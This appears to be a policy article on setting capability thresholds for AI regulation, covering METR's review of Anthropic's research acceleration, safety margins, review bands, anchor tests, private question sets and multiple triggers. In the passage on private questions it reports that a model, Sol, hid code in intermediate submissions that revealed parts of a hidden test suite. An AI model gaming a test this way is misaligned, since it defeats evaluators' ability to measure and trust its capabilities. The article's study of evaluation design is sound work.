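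Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

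The cutoff of 2 is inside that interval. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The index figure alone can't show whether it has been. Some of the acceleration came from causes other than AI. METR's best guess is about a fifth, and Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate.

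Anterola and colleagues' rule requires a fivefold acceleration. The same measurement would give a clear answer under that rule, because the whole interval is far below 5. A distant cutoff is easy to apply for now, but that doesn't make it the right one. There is also no neutral party to decide the dispute. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

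### Margins and review bands

The simplest remedy for measurement error is to set the working cutoff below the intended one. Suppose a regulator intends a cutoff of 160 on the Epoch index, and scores have 90% ranges about 5 points wide, as GPT-5.5's does. A cutoff of 157.5 would catch a model with a true score of 160 about 95% of the time. It would also cover some models about nine weeks of progress behind the intended cutoff. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

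A margin can allow for random error around a sound measurement, but it can't correct for a harness that lowers a model's score by 37 points. A margin wide enough to cover METR's intervals would also include a great many weaker models.

A review band builds the uncertainty into the rule. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Britain's nuclear industry. The risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call that test vague, so a band for AI needs clearer instructions.

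For example, a regulator could exempt models below 155, impose the full duties on those above 162 and review those in between. The developer of a model under review would notify the regulator, which would have 60 days to retest it. The law would also need a rule for when the regulator misses the deadline. Imposing the full duties by default would protect the public but penalize the developer for the regulator's delay, while exempting the model would reward a developer that supplies information slowly.

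Some models will fall close to each edge of the band. But a small error at the lower edge affects only whether a review takes place, not whether a company immediately faces €20 million in costs.

### Keeping the scale and the questions

Anchor tests keep a cutoff at roughly the same level when an index changes. The publisher runs the old and new versions on the same models and converts one scale into the other. If three models score 45, 50 and 58 on the old version and 38, 42 and 49 on the new one, an old cutoff of 50 becomes 42. Converting the cutoff this way would prevent most accidental releases of the kind Astra's two index scores suggest.

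Converting a cutoff to a new version fails if the new version ranks the models in a different order. When a revision removes whole fields, as in the GDPx example, no single cutoff can preserve every model's earlier classification. A regulator could let models keep their existing status and apply the new version only to later ones. It also needs to introduce each new test before the old one saturates, because strong models' scores on a saturated test can't be used to link it to the new one.

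Keeping questions private makes it harder to train for a test. ARC Prize keeps some games from the public, and Artificial Analysis' new workflow test has a private set. But private questions now have to be kept secret from the model as well as its developer. In METR's evaluation, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of a hidden test suite.

Secret questions also make it harder for a company to predict its result. Practice questions help only if they are as hard as the secret ones, and Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.8% on the official test. A regulator could publish the average difference in scores between the two sets, or let companies submit an early version of a model for a confidential score.

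### Several triggers and advance notice

A law can cover any model that meets at least one of several triggers, such as a compute figure, an index score or a test in each dangerous domain. If three triggers each missed 20% of dangerous models independently, together they would miss only 0.8%. In practice they would miss more, because compute and general scores rise together and tend to miss the same specialised models. Adding triggers also increases false alarms. If three triggers each wrongly covered 10% of harmless models independently, together they would cover about 27%.

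Several published triggers are more predictable for a developer than one vague standard, but the developer can check some earlier than others. It knows roughly how much compute it will use in advance, but it learns the test score only after it has paid for training. It may never be able to calculate its rank, because that depends on what its rivals do.

Kumar and Manning suggest a partial solution for moving cutoffs. The regulator would measure the largest existing model at the start of a period and apply that figure for the next three months. A company would then know the current cutoff, though a long training run could still end under a different one. The law could instead apply whichever cutoff is in force on the day training starts, but developers might then rush to start large runs before each change.

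A test-based trigger needs similar rules. The regulator would publish which test version, harness and effort setting it uses and how it treats cheating, and give notice before changing any of these. Long notice periods are a problem because tests go out of date quickly. Three months' notice would be short for a company planning a product, but ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about that time.

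The notice a company needs depends on the duty. It can budget for a €1 million examination even if it learns late that its model is covered, whereas an unexpected ban on release could waste the whole cost of training. Regulators could use a compute figure to give the company early notice of tests, then use an index score to decide whether the finished model needs review.
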